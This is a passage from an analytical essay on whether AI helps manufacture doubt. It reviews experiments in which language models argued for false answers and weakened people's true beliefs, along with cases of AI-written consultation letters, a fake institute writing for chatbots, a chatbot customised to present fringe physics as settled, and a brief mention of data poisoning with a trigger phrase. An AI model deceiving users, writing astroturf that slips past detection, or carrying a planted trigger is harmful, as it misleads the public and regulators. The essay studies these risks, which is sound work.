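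Another result from Danry and colleagues gives more support to the idea that doubt is easy to produce. They checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be correct if the explanation were true. Deceptive feedback raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid but by only 0.57 when it was not. It lowered belief in true headlines by almost the same amount in both cases, 1.22 points with a valid explanation and 1.26 with an invalid one. The researchers conclude that people need a logical argument before they accept something false, but will give up something true without one. If they are right, creating doubt takes less skill than creating false belief. But the difference in validity's effect between true and false headlines was not statistically significant, and the study used only 28 headlines.

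They also report that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones, moving ratings of headlines by 0.68 points compared with 0.39. This gap is less alarming than it sounds because most people already leaned toward the correct answer before they heard from the AI, so an honest explanation usually agreed with them and had little to change.

GPT-3 is much weaker than the models people use now. A newer model would probably change belief in both kinds of headline more, but there is no obvious reason it would affect one more than the other. The setting may matter more than the model. The AI in this experiment acted as a fact-checker, and people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more when it deceived them. A company that wanted to create doubt would rarely have a fact-checker's authority.

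### Quiz questions with a right answer

Liu and colleagues had 888 people answer ten quiz questions with two options each, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Those who chatted with Claude got 82.4% right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding, but had smaller effects in both directions (78.0% and 62.4%).

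Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it was deceptive and raised it by 12.2 when it was honest. But accuracy that starts at 70% has more room to fall than to rise. Measured in odds, the two effects were almost equal, since Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.0 when honest and divided them by 1.9 when deceptive. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, deception had the larger effect even in odds. From a starting point of 75.3%, accuracy rose by 8.3 points when the model was honest and fell by 17.5 when it was deceptive, so the odds were multiplied by 1.7 and divided by 2.2 respectively.

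Claude's deception became less effective as the quiz went on. The share of people who followed it when it argued for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline when it argued for right ones. People also followed the AI less after it had argued against an answer they were sure of. So a chatbot that argues against something people know well may lose some of its influence over their other beliefs.

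*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found much less learning of this kind. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. Students who never learned the correct answers were as easy to persuade after four wrong arguments as after four right ones. The difference between the two studies may be due to their quiz questions. In the study with Claude, people who worked alone got 70% right, but the students got only about half of theirs right, so they had less knowledge to help them notice the AI's mistakes.

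One of the student experiments tested confident true beliefs. The last conversation for each of 420 students was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and that confidence averaged 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 42% of the students who talked to it. Other students saw only a message that stated the wrong answer, and 17% of them switched.

This is far more than the conspiracy experiments would suggest, where by the same arithmetic a person at 0.95 would fall only to about 0.92. The gap is probably because the students had little basis for their confidence in their puzzle answers, unlike most people who are confident that smoking kills. The result shows that AI can overturn a confident belief, but it probably overstates how easily AI could overturn a well-supported one.

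The students were also more willing to give up wrong answers than right ones. In their first conversation, the AI disagreed with them only on questions where they were confident. When it did, it persuaded 84% of those who had been wrong and 57% of those who had been right. Both groups were confident, so this comparison separates the effect of truth from the effect of arguing against a student's belief. On the questions they were least sure about, though, the AI was at least as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones.

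When students could check an AI's record, that record strongly affected how many of them it persuaded. After four conversations in which they learned that the AI was right, it talked 67% of them out of the correct answer they were most confident in. When they learned that it was wrong each time, it still persuaded 21%. An assistant that people find reliable on everyday matters could therefore do a lot of damage with one misleading argument. On many of the subjects that doubt campaigns choose, such as whether a chemical will cause cancer in 20 years, nobody learns the answer soon enough to judge the AI by it.

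### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. These methods worked mainly by getting the models to use more facts and evidence, or at least claims that looked like evidence, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

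This study doesn't fit any of the four cases because its political issues were mostly matters of opinion, but it does suggest why persuasion and accuracy can conflict. Each side of an issue has a limited number of good facts, and a model that has to keep producing facts may start to use doubtful ones. That doesn't mean the false claims were what persuaded people.

*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the idea that evidence matters most. Its debunking experiment compared several versions of the AI, and only the one that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument did credibly worse than the standard version. Telling the AI to be brief cut its replies from about 1,226 words per conversation to 588, but made no credible difference to how far belief fell.

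If this also holds for true claims, a chatbot that only asks pointed questions may create little doubt. It would need facts that seem to count against the claim, and these are scarcer when the claim is true and well supported. Liu and colleagues found that people were more likely to go along with persuaders who used words such as "completely" and "totally", and that Claude used these words more often than human persuaders did. This style may not suit a campaign that says the science is unsettled, because such a campaign can't sound equally certain about everything, though it can still insist that nothing has been proved.

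### Comparing the four cases

The table gives the main results for each case. The figures for the headlines compare deceptive explanations with honest ones on a five-point scale.

| Claim | AI argues for it | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Liu and colleagues: right answers rise from 70% to 82% | Liu and colleagues: right answers fall from 70% to 55%. Danry and colleagues: ratings of headlines are 1.41 points lower. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*: 57% give up a confident right answer |
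| False | Costello and colleagues: belief rises by 13.6 points out of 100. Danry and colleagues: ratings of headlines are 1.03 points higher | Costello and colleagues: belief falls by 12.1 points out of 100. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*: 84% give up a confident wrong answer |

Three sets of experiments with different models and different kinds of claim found that AI can weaken true beliefs, including some that people hold confidently.

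There is much less evidence that AI weakens true beliefs more easily than it creates false ones. Only Danry and colleagues measured both effects on the same scale without forcing a choice between two answers. In their study, AI created about as much doubt as false belief for headlines, and somewhat more doubt for trivia. The results from DeepSeek also lean towards doubt being easier to create, but those from Claude do not. The students gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which suggests that people who feel sure of a true claim have some protection that people with false beliefs lack.

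Even if AI is equally good at both, creating doubt could still take less effort, because a small drop in confidence may be enough to stop people acting. None of these experiments measured how large a drop that takes. They recorded how far beliefs moved, and in one case what people would post, but not whether anyone stopped doing something they would otherwise have done.

A better test would start with people who firmly accept an established finding, such as the safety of a common vaccine. One AI would raise doubts without offering a rival explanation, and another would argue for a specific false one. The researchers would measure belief, certainty and willingness to act immediately afterward and again some weeks later. They would also have to undo any harm, which is one reason such an experiment is difficult to run.

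### From the laboratory to unsought messages

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and knew they had to read what the AI wrote. In the conspiracy experiments, they had also chosen the subject, and the conversation opened with their own words. Most people who receive an unsolicited message from a stranger ignore it. If a campaign contacts a million people, one in fifty replies, and each conversation lowers belief by 12 points, the average fall across the million is about a quarter of a point.

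Participants also hear only one side. Outside the laboratory, someone who starts to doubt a vaccine may talk to a doctor or a friend, or ask another chatbot. Costello and colleagues measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation, before participants could do any of this. They also found that people who used AI often were harder to persuade, so the effects may shrink as more people get used to AI.

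In some ways, the experiments may understate how persuasive AI would be in practice. The consent form in the conspiracy studies included a warning that the information might be inaccurate, and Liu and colleagues told quiz-takers that their partner's advice might not be helpful. A real campaign would give no such warning. It could also return to the same people for years, whereas nobody in the conspiracy studies had more than one conversation meant to mislead them.

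In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used a more natural setting, in which 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. The researchers gave the model a hidden aim in some of the conversations. The existing methods they tested for detecting manipulation did not track how far people's beliefs moved. But even these participants had come to the AI with a question, so the results apply better to a chatbot that people already consult than to an unsolicited message. A company that wanted to create doubt would usually find the unsolicited message easier to arrange.

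## Which parts of a doubt campaign has AI taken over?

Most documented uses of AI up to December 2026 involved producing text that seemed to come from ordinary citizens or independent researchers, often for regulators to read. Few looked like the conversations in these experiments.

### Letters from smokers

In the month to 15 June 2026, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked the public for views on revising its tobacco rules. It wanted tighter limits on products such as e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches and heated tobacco. It received more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000.

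The Dutch broadcaster NOS and the journalism programme Pointer investigated where the responses to the European tobacco consultation came from. According to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026), they analysed about 65,000 responses from 15 countries using statistical models and Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They judged that AI had very probably written 35% of the responses entirely, which National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) puts at 22,500 responses. In the Netherlands, the share was 71% of 786 responses.

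The investigators traced most of the Dutch ones to "Your Voice Your Choice", a tool owned by Philip Morris International. Yellow posters in tobacco shops, emails to customers and the website of the company's heated tobacco brand led people to it, and the company's name appeared only in small print. Users answered questions about whether they smoked, what they used and which aspects of the issue mattered to them. The tool then wrote a first-person letter, ready to send to the Commission.

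The tool's menu offered eleven aspects according to the National Committee Against Smoking, or twelve according to NL Times, and only one favoured stricter rules. All the optional "further concerns" were objections to regulation. In automated tests, the tool often added arguments the user had not picked, such as that stricter rules could backfire. The investigators linked 370 Dutch responses to the tool with high confidence, and only six of those supported stricter rules.

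Philip Morris replied that users had kept full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*, also reports that the company accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, reports that the company denied steering the responses in any direction.

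The company is right that real people used the tool. They had to scan a code, answer the questions and submit the result through the Commission's website, which requires an account. Zaruk argues in *EU Nicotine Consultations* that they did so because they had quit smoking with vapes or pouches and wanted to keep them. Eunews (2026) reports that Clearing the Air, the website that published this argument, had itself campaigned for people to respond. Many users probably opposed the rules before they saw a poster. But being able to edit a letter matters little if most people send it unchanged, and it is hard to say the tool didn't steer users when its menu had only one option for the other side.

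The figure of 22,500 also includes people who asked an ordinary chatbot, rather than the tool, to help them write, which doesn't show whose opinion they were expressing. It may include other companies' campaigns too. Synhaeve, Oosterhuis and Krul (2026) state in a Dutch parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. The only firm attribution in these accounts is for 370 Dutch letters, about 47% of the Dutch responses that the investigators examined.

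Nobody in this campaign disputed that smoking kills. The letters argued that alternative products are less harmful than cigarettes, which is probably true of most of them, and that regulation might do more harm than good. So the campaign gave officials reasons to doubt that the rules would work and that citizens wanted them. A campaign can raise the second doubt with just a large number of names and no argument about health.

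It isn't known whether the campaign worked. The Commission condemned the alleged steering and told reporters that it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses, which its officials were still processing in October. The clearest consequence so far is an August ruling by the Dutch advertising watchdog that the campaign broke the national ban on tobacco advertising, as DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports. TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) adds that the watchdog found that the campaign strongly steered people, partly because it opened with the warning "Your freedom of choice is at risk". But the ruling was about praising tobacco products, and would not obviously apply to a company that used the same tool to oppose a limit on a solvent.

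### What AI changed about the letters

Tobacco companies collected letters from citizens well before LLMs were available. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of individual responses from e-cigarette users to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry campaign's template. *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026) found several large groups of near-identical responses among 18,477 sent to the European Commission in autumn 2025.

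High turnout in consultations isn't new, and it doesn't prove that anything improper happened. Medical Brief reports that an earlier EU call for evidence on tobacco drew more than 24,000 responses, while calls of that length average about 354. A columnist in The Critic points out that 4.6 million people answered a 2018 EU consultation on daylight saving time without any conspiracy.

AI changed the wording of the letters. Researchers caught the Australian and EU tax campaigns by looking for repeated text, and a tool that writes a new letter for each person leaves much less of it to find. The Dutch investigators needed an AI detector, statistical models and access to the tool, and even then they could attribute fewer than half of the responses with high confidence. An official may also be more likely to believe that 50 people each thought about the question if their letters are worded differently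 than if they are copies.

AI also reduces the effort a campaign needs from its supporters. That effort has been scarce enough that a vaping firm reportedly offered financial incentives for responses to an Irish consultation (*Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told*, The Irish Times, 2024). A tool that turns a few taps on a phone into a full letter might achieve the same for less money.

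### The British vaping consultation

The first documented case of large-scale automated responses to a public health consultation probably involved no language model. In October 2023, the UK government consulted the public on several smoking and vaping proposals, including restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses, and the health department flagged 90,835 (76%) as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes how Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore documented the case using government reports and a freedom of information request.

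Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the details of Maani and Gilmore's paper. Every flagged response contained only multiple-choice answers, with no free text. All but two answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. A short script of the kind programmers have written for decades could have produced these responses. *The Guardian* described the senders as AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore mention only bots and automation.

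They also could not find out who was responsible. They consider the pattern consistent with earlier tobacco industry campaigns. Organised campaigns produced 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to a previous UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging. But a vape seller or one angry customer with some programming skill could also have written the script. The department withheld the technical data behind its decisions, so nobody outside it has checked whether it flagged the right responses.

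If the department was right, a crude method could have greatly distorted the results. Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, but if officials had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them. That total alone could have badly misled an official about what the genuine respondents thought, even if the official had read none of the arguments.

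The attempt failed, however, and the ban went ahead. The flagged responses came at high speed from a few internet addresses, many were duplicates, and they had skipped steps that a person filling in the form would have had to follow. Officials removed them before drawing any conclusions. The number of responses left matches the figure of nearly 28,000 in a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament.

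An LLM could have filled the empty boxes with varied and plausible opinions, but the responses would still have come from the same few addresses. An AI agent that can operate a web browser could have worked through the form page by page, as a person does, and the sender could have spread the traffic over more addresses. Current models can easily do this, although no one has documented it in a consultation. Maani told *The Guardian* that officials don't know about the campaigns they fail to catch. The known cases may therefore make automated campaigns look clumsier than they are on average, and they don't show how common the better ones are.

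### Disputed emails in California

In 2025, southern California's air quality agency proposed a rule to encourage people to buy heat pumps instead of gas heaters, and it received about 20,000 comments opposing the rule. People dispute whether the citizens who appeared to send them had agreed to take part. The agency's executive director got an email thanking him for opposing the rule that his own staff had drafted.

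QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency tried to check by contacting 172 of the people whose names were on the comments. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comment. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group, reached four more people, none of whom had sent a comment.

The campaign ran on software from CiviClick, which sells "AI-powered advocacy tools". CiviClick's client was a consultant with ties to the gas industry. The company denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. It says that real people answer questions about how a policy would affect them, and that AI tailors an email to their answers. That would make the software similar to the Philip Morris tool.

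The evidence against this is suggestive but thin. Even if the five people had been selected at random, a result of three out of five would mean that the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random selection, because someone puzzled by a message about a comment they never wrote may be more likely to answer it, or more likely to delete it as spam. People also forget what they have clicked on.

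A campaign may not need AI to forge public comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and investigators later concluded that about 18 million were fake. A single college student had submitted millions of them. New York's attorney general fined companies that had sent comments in the names of real people. The forgers mainly needed a list of names, though an LLM could make such comments more varied.

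The agency's board rejected the rule in June 2025 by seven votes to five. The vote was close enough that 20,000 comments could have changed the result. But board members had other reasons to vote against the rule, such as the cost to homeowners, and opponents were lobbying them in other ways. The campaign more plausibly affected the decision here than in the other two consultations, but the evidence of what AI did is weakest here.

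### Apparent experts

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports between 6 and 14 August 2026, totalling more than 560,000 words. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes an investigation by *The Guardian* that found no evidence that the institute existed as a legal entity anywhere. The institute lists no address and names no researchers. A New York production company had registered its website with the US Justice Department as material the company distributed for the Israeli government.

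Nearly all of the website's reports have titles that are questions someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The website's makers used technology designed to get chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to cite its contents. An LLM probably wrote much of the text, since 73 of the reports appeared in two days.

The reports draw heavily on real institutions, including UN agencies and Amnesty International, and often create doubt by qualifying what those institutions found. When human rights organisations accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid, the reports point out that no court has issued a final verdict. *The Guardian* counted this formula in 20 of them. Fifty-five reports attribute casualty and aid figures to "a party to the events", a phrase they use for Israeli figures as well as Palestinian ones. Each qualification may be accurate, but repeating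 often enough that no court has ruled suggests that nobody can know whether the accusations are true. Readers will disagree about how well supported the accusations are, and so about whether this counts as manufactured doubt, but a tobacco company could use the same technique.

Earlier front groups had to convince reporters and officials, who might phone the institute or ask to speak to its director. A chatbot that searches the web may look only at the text. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that scientists learn what not to read by spending years among other experts, and that LLMs have not had this training. If they are right, a fake institute that would fool few journalists might still fool a chatbot, and so reach people who trust it. This is plausible, but to show that it works, somebody would have to compare chatbots'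 answers before and after the institute's reports appeared and trace the differences to those reports.

The registration is also why anyone could identify the sponsor so quickly. American law requires people who distribute political material for a foreign government to register. A chemical company that set up a similar institute to defend its own product in the United States would not have to register under that law.

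A 2025 paper, *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO2-Global Warming Hypothesis*, presented an AI as an expert by listing Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as its lead author. The paper disputed that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming. Its four human co-authors included Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who had disputed climate science for years and received more than a million dollars from fossil fuel interests. The paper appeared in *Science of Climate Change*, a journal published by a Norwegian group of climate sceptics.

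Readers who think of AI as neutral may find Grok more convincing as an author than they would find another paper by Soon. John Hill had a similar reason for preferring science to advertising in 1953. But an LLM will usually develop whatever argument its users guide it towards. If Grok would have produced a paper for either side, the fact that it produced this one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. The paper's data and reasoning could still matter, but readers would have to judge them as if Soon had written every word.

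Collins and colleagues give an example of models readily writing up findings that can't be right. They asked several models to draft a journal article about a collision between a black hole and a neutron star ten times as massive as the sun. Neutron stars can't be much heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the models noticed the error. None noticed that the detector in question could not have picked up the signal. A campaign can therefore easily get something resembling a scientific paper, but it still has to find a journal to publish it and somebody respectable to vouch for it.

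### Criticism of studies

Of the jobs in a doubt campaign, AI may be best at replying quickly to new studies, as the tobacco industry's research committee did for decades. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Tony Cox, a risk analyst in Denver, was developing an AI tool to examine epidemiological studies, which look at patterns of disease in populations. The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's lobby group, was helping to fund the work. Cox had chaired the committee that advised the EPA on air pollution during the first Trump administration, and he had long questioned the evidence that fine particles in the air cause deaths.

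His tool looks for studies that treat a correlation as proof of a cause. This is a real problem. People in polluted districts also tend to be poorer, for example, so they may die earlier for other reasons, and even a careful study may not adjust for income well enough. The reports described a tool still under development. They are evidence that an industry group was willing to fund it, but they don't show that it has weakened anyone's confidence in a finding.

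AI can find real errors. In 2024 a study in the journal *Chemosphere* warned about a flame retardant in black plastic kitchen utensils. The researchers estimated that a person might take in 34,700 nanograms a day, and compared this with a safe limit that they calculated by multiplying 7,000 by 60. They wrote 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made the estimated intake look like more than 80% of the limit when it was about 8%. A chemist noticed the mistake after newspapers had told people to throw out their spatulas. The management scholar Ethan Mollick then asked OpenAI's o1 model to check the paper's mathematics, and it found the same error. Models have improved a great deal since then.

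Making that correction was right, even though it would have pleased plastics manufacturers. Science would be better if an AI checked every paper before publication, but it is a problem when someone checks only the papers they dislike.

Suppose 20 equally good studies have tested whether the solvent in the citizen's water causes cancer. Each of the 14 that found it does doubles her odds that this is true, and each of the six that found no effect halves them. If she starts out 50% confident that the solvent causes cancer, she ends up more than 99% confident. Now suppose that half of the studies on each side contain a flaw that makes them worthless. The table shows what she should conclude after all the flawed studies are removed, and what happens if the factory's owner has only the 14 that found it causes cancer checked.

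| Which studies somebody checks | Finding harm | Finding no harm | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 6 | 0.996 |
| All 20 | 7 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Only the 14 that found harm | 7 | 6 | 0.67 |

After the one-sided check, the citizen no longer supports closing the factory, because her credence has fallen below her threshold of 0.8. All seven flaws on the owner's list are real, so a fact-checker would have to confirm them. This works like selective sharing, except that the owner passes on flaws instead of results. She could protect herself by assuming that the other six studies are just as flawed, but only if she knows that nobody has checked them.

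An AI tool can be one-sided even if its owner runs it on every study. A program that searches for unjustified claims about causes will mostly flag studies that claim to have found a cause. Studies that find no effect have different faults. They may have too few participants, stop too early, or use animals that hardly react to the chemical, as happened with rats in research on bisphenol A. A tool that doesn't check for those faults will miss them, but its owner could still truthfully tell a regulator that the same program had examined all the evidence.

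An LLM asked for the weaknesses of a study will nearly always find some, because every study has some. For example, no trial has assigned people to smoke for 30 years, so "correlation is not causation" applies in some form to most of the evidence on smoking in humans. If an LLM would make the same criticism of almost any study in a field, that criticism is little evidence that a particular study is wrong. But a reader who sees it applied to a single paper, in fluent technical language, may well take it as strong evidence against that paper.

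Of the tasks in a doubt campaign, criticising studies has the widest gap between what AI could do and what anyone has documented. In the consultation cases, actual campaigns used AI. For criticism of studies, there is a tool that an industry group helped pay for and plenty of evidence that models can do the work, but no known case in which AI-written criticism delayed a rule. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because a consultant who submits 40 pages of objections to a regulator doesn't have to explain how they were written, and the objections might be good.

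### Crowding the scientific record

More papers mean more work for the people who judge them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the volunteers who screen them were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to *Times Higher Education*.

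Nothing suggests that doubt campaigns wrote these papers. Most of them probably come from researchers who can now write faster and whose careers depend on publishing. ArXiv mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, while a company defending a pesticide would care more about toxicology journals.

But a large increase in honest papers could still help a propagandist, because small studies misled more often than large ones in Weatherall and colleagues' model. If AI leads scientists to publish ten small studies where they would once have published one large one, a campaign that shares only the studies that favour its side will have more to share, without having paid for any of them. The extra papers would also leave experts less time to point out the weak ones. No one has measured either effect.

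Chatbots might also pick up bad science from a crowded scientific record and pass it on. Collins and colleagues tested part of this in a study finished in 2026. They took twenty papers from viXra, a website for physics outside the mainstream. Ten were about gravitational waves and ten were about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force and which nobody has derived from theory. They uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT and told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

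Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether the fine structure constant can be expressed through a number that describes salt crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT's answer, that there was no known relationship, scored 7 and 8. The customised version's answer, a fluent explanation of how it can, scored 0 from both. Scores for the other questions about the constant followed much the same pattern. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject, and writing the instructions took a few more. The customisation required no retraining of the model.

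This shows that one person can cheaply build a chatbot that presents fringe science as settled, and that a member of the public might not notice, but not that chatbots repeat fringe science without being set up to. Ordinary ChatGPT did well on the same questions, and Collins and colleagues think this is because mainstream science dominates the internet. If so, crowding would have to change that balance before it changed the answers. That is hardly possible for smoking and cancer, but it might be possible for an obscure chemical with only a dozen papers about it, where 124 new reports would outnumber everything else.

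Collins and colleagues also cite research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. A doubt campaign would have to teach a model to doubt a well-known finding that thousands of other documents support, which is probably much harder.

### What campaigns still lack

The tobacco and oil companies' files show that they had too few credible scientists and people who could keep a secret, and that they struggled to reply quickly. AI helps most with speed. A company can now use it to produce a competent critique of a new study within minutes of publication, and a different letter for every customer willing to sign one.

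AI helps much less with credibility. The climate paper with Grok as its lead author had to rely on human contrarians whose funding reporters had exposed ten years earlier. An LLM can't supply even one of the five independent scientists that the American Petroleum Institute wanted. It can write what such a scientist might say, but an official deciding whether to delay a rule will still want to know who said it. The Hanover Institute avoided this problem by writing for chatbots, but it isn't yet clear whether that is a real substitute for credibility.

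Philip Morris also depended on posters in shops across several countries, a list of customers' email addresses and a brand website that smokers already visited, none of which had anything to do with AI. A newcomer with the same language model but without these resources would have struggled to find thousands of willing signatories. It could have invented signatories, as someone apparently did in Britain, but a filter might then have removed them all.

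Using AI could make a doubt campaign easier or harder to keep secret. A campaign that uses an LLM needs fewer copywriters and consultants, so fewer people could leak its plans or publicize their work, as Porter Novelli did by entering its work for a prize. But investigators can test a tool that is open to the public. The Dutch journalists ran the Philip Morris tool repeatedly with known answers and recorded which arguments it added. They couldn't have tested a copywriter at Hill & Knowlton this way. Outsiders also couldn't test an AI that a company kept in-house to draft objections for its own experts to sign.

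## Can AI make people distrust evidence in general?

The campaigns described so far each had a specific target, such as a tobacco rule or the findings of human rights groups. AI could also lower people's confidence in evidence of every kind, even if nobody planned it. People who learn that they fell for a fabrication might trust the next genuine video less. Others might begin to doubt genuine videos without ever having seen a fake, because they have heard that fakes are now easy to make.

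Bayes' rule shows why merely hearing about fakes can make someone trust evidence less. Suppose a voter sees a video of a mayor taking a bribe. She thinks such a video would turn up half the time if he took one and 0.5% of the time if he didn't, so its likelihood ratio is 100. Then she learns how easily his enemies could fake it, and decides that it would turn up 5% of the time even if he were innocent. The ratio falls to 10. Her added caution is justified if fakes really are that common, but not if she overestimates how common they are, which would help a guilty mayor.

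People can start to distrust real evidence before many fakes are in circulation. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examines Sudan, where a civil war began in April 2023. AI-made disinformation was still limited there, but people often dismissed genuine recordings as deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people in sound or video.

### Calling a true story fake

In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that deepfakes could help guilty people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The more the public knew about deepfakes, the more believable it would be to call a real recording fake. They named this benefit the liar's dividend.

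In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four real politicians, two from each party. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the report fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the researchers compared these statements with no response.

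Among participants who had read about the remark, calling it fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim focused on uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no response, compared with 32% to 34% after a claim that the remark was fake. Even people from the other party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

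It is less clear that the politicians gained by creating doubt. The last experiment used the most direct question, whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician didn't respond, 44% of people believed so, compared with 36% and 35% after the two claims of fakery, when more people were undecided. But the earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief between the same conditions. Some voters may simply like a politician who fights back.

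The dividend may also owe little to AI. In the remaining experiment, calling the report fake won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could have been chance. Politicians were making plain denials long before deepfakes existed. Schiff and colleagues mention that plain denials may also work better now because people have heard so much about false information.

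### When the evidence is on video

Calling a video fake raised support in only one of four comparisons, which came from the two experiments that used video as well as text. In that comparison, made in November 2022 just after an election, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

Schiff and colleagues had expected a smaller effect for video because they thought people would consider it harder to fake than text. The wording may also have mattered, since the politician only had to deny a written report but had to claim that a video was a deepfake. Video generators have improved a great deal since 2022, so viewers now have better reasons to believe such a claim.

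Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech, and told them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale, while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

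Apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work, which probably lowered the ratings by itself, so the dividend may be smaller than it looks. The experiment can't show that lying beats silence, because no group saw the video without a response. The researchers estimate that only about a sixth of the gap in ratings came from people thinking the video was manipulated, and this part best fits Chesney and Citron's idea.

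### Denials outside the laboratory

In September 2025, a video spread of someone throwing things out of an upstairs window of the White House. President Trump's press team had indicated that it was real, but Trump told reporters it was probably AI. The Associated Press reported that he also said he might have to blame AI if something really bad happened. He may have been mistaken about the video, which mattered little, but his remark about blaming AI almost exactly describes the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

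Such a denial doesn't always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and other political figures, but the recording was genuine. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post. About 91% expressed distrust of his statement, and only two accepted it. Some commenters cited his reputation, and others argued that AI could not yet imitate the insider jokes and overlapping voices. People who comment on a politician's post are not typical of the public, and the argument about what AI can't imitate is much weaker now than in 2023.

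Defendants have also tried it in court. The Wikipedia article *Liar's dividend* gives the example of Guy Reffitt, who was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested that evidence against him might be AI-generated, but the jury convicted him. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that at the International Criminal Court such a claim can help a defendant even if it doesn't persuade the judges. For example, if a video shows a commander giving an unlawful order, he can say that someone cloned his voice. Prosecutors may then have to spend months and call experts to prove that the voice is real. He would gain time, much as Philip Morris did with its "sand in the gears".

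The same suspicion can also hurt honest people. During the Iran war of 2026, there were so many AI-made videos that people mistook real ones for fakes, including one from Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, according to Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend*. This suspicion made it harder for him to show that he was alive, and in March *The New York Times* reported that he had posted a "proof of life" video.

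### Warnings and labels

Warnings about AI could add to this suspicion. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 experiment that divided 897 Canadians into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how to make fake news with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, using an invented story about Putin's conviction for war crimes. Another learned how to make art with the same tools, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four made with AI, and said whether each event had happened.

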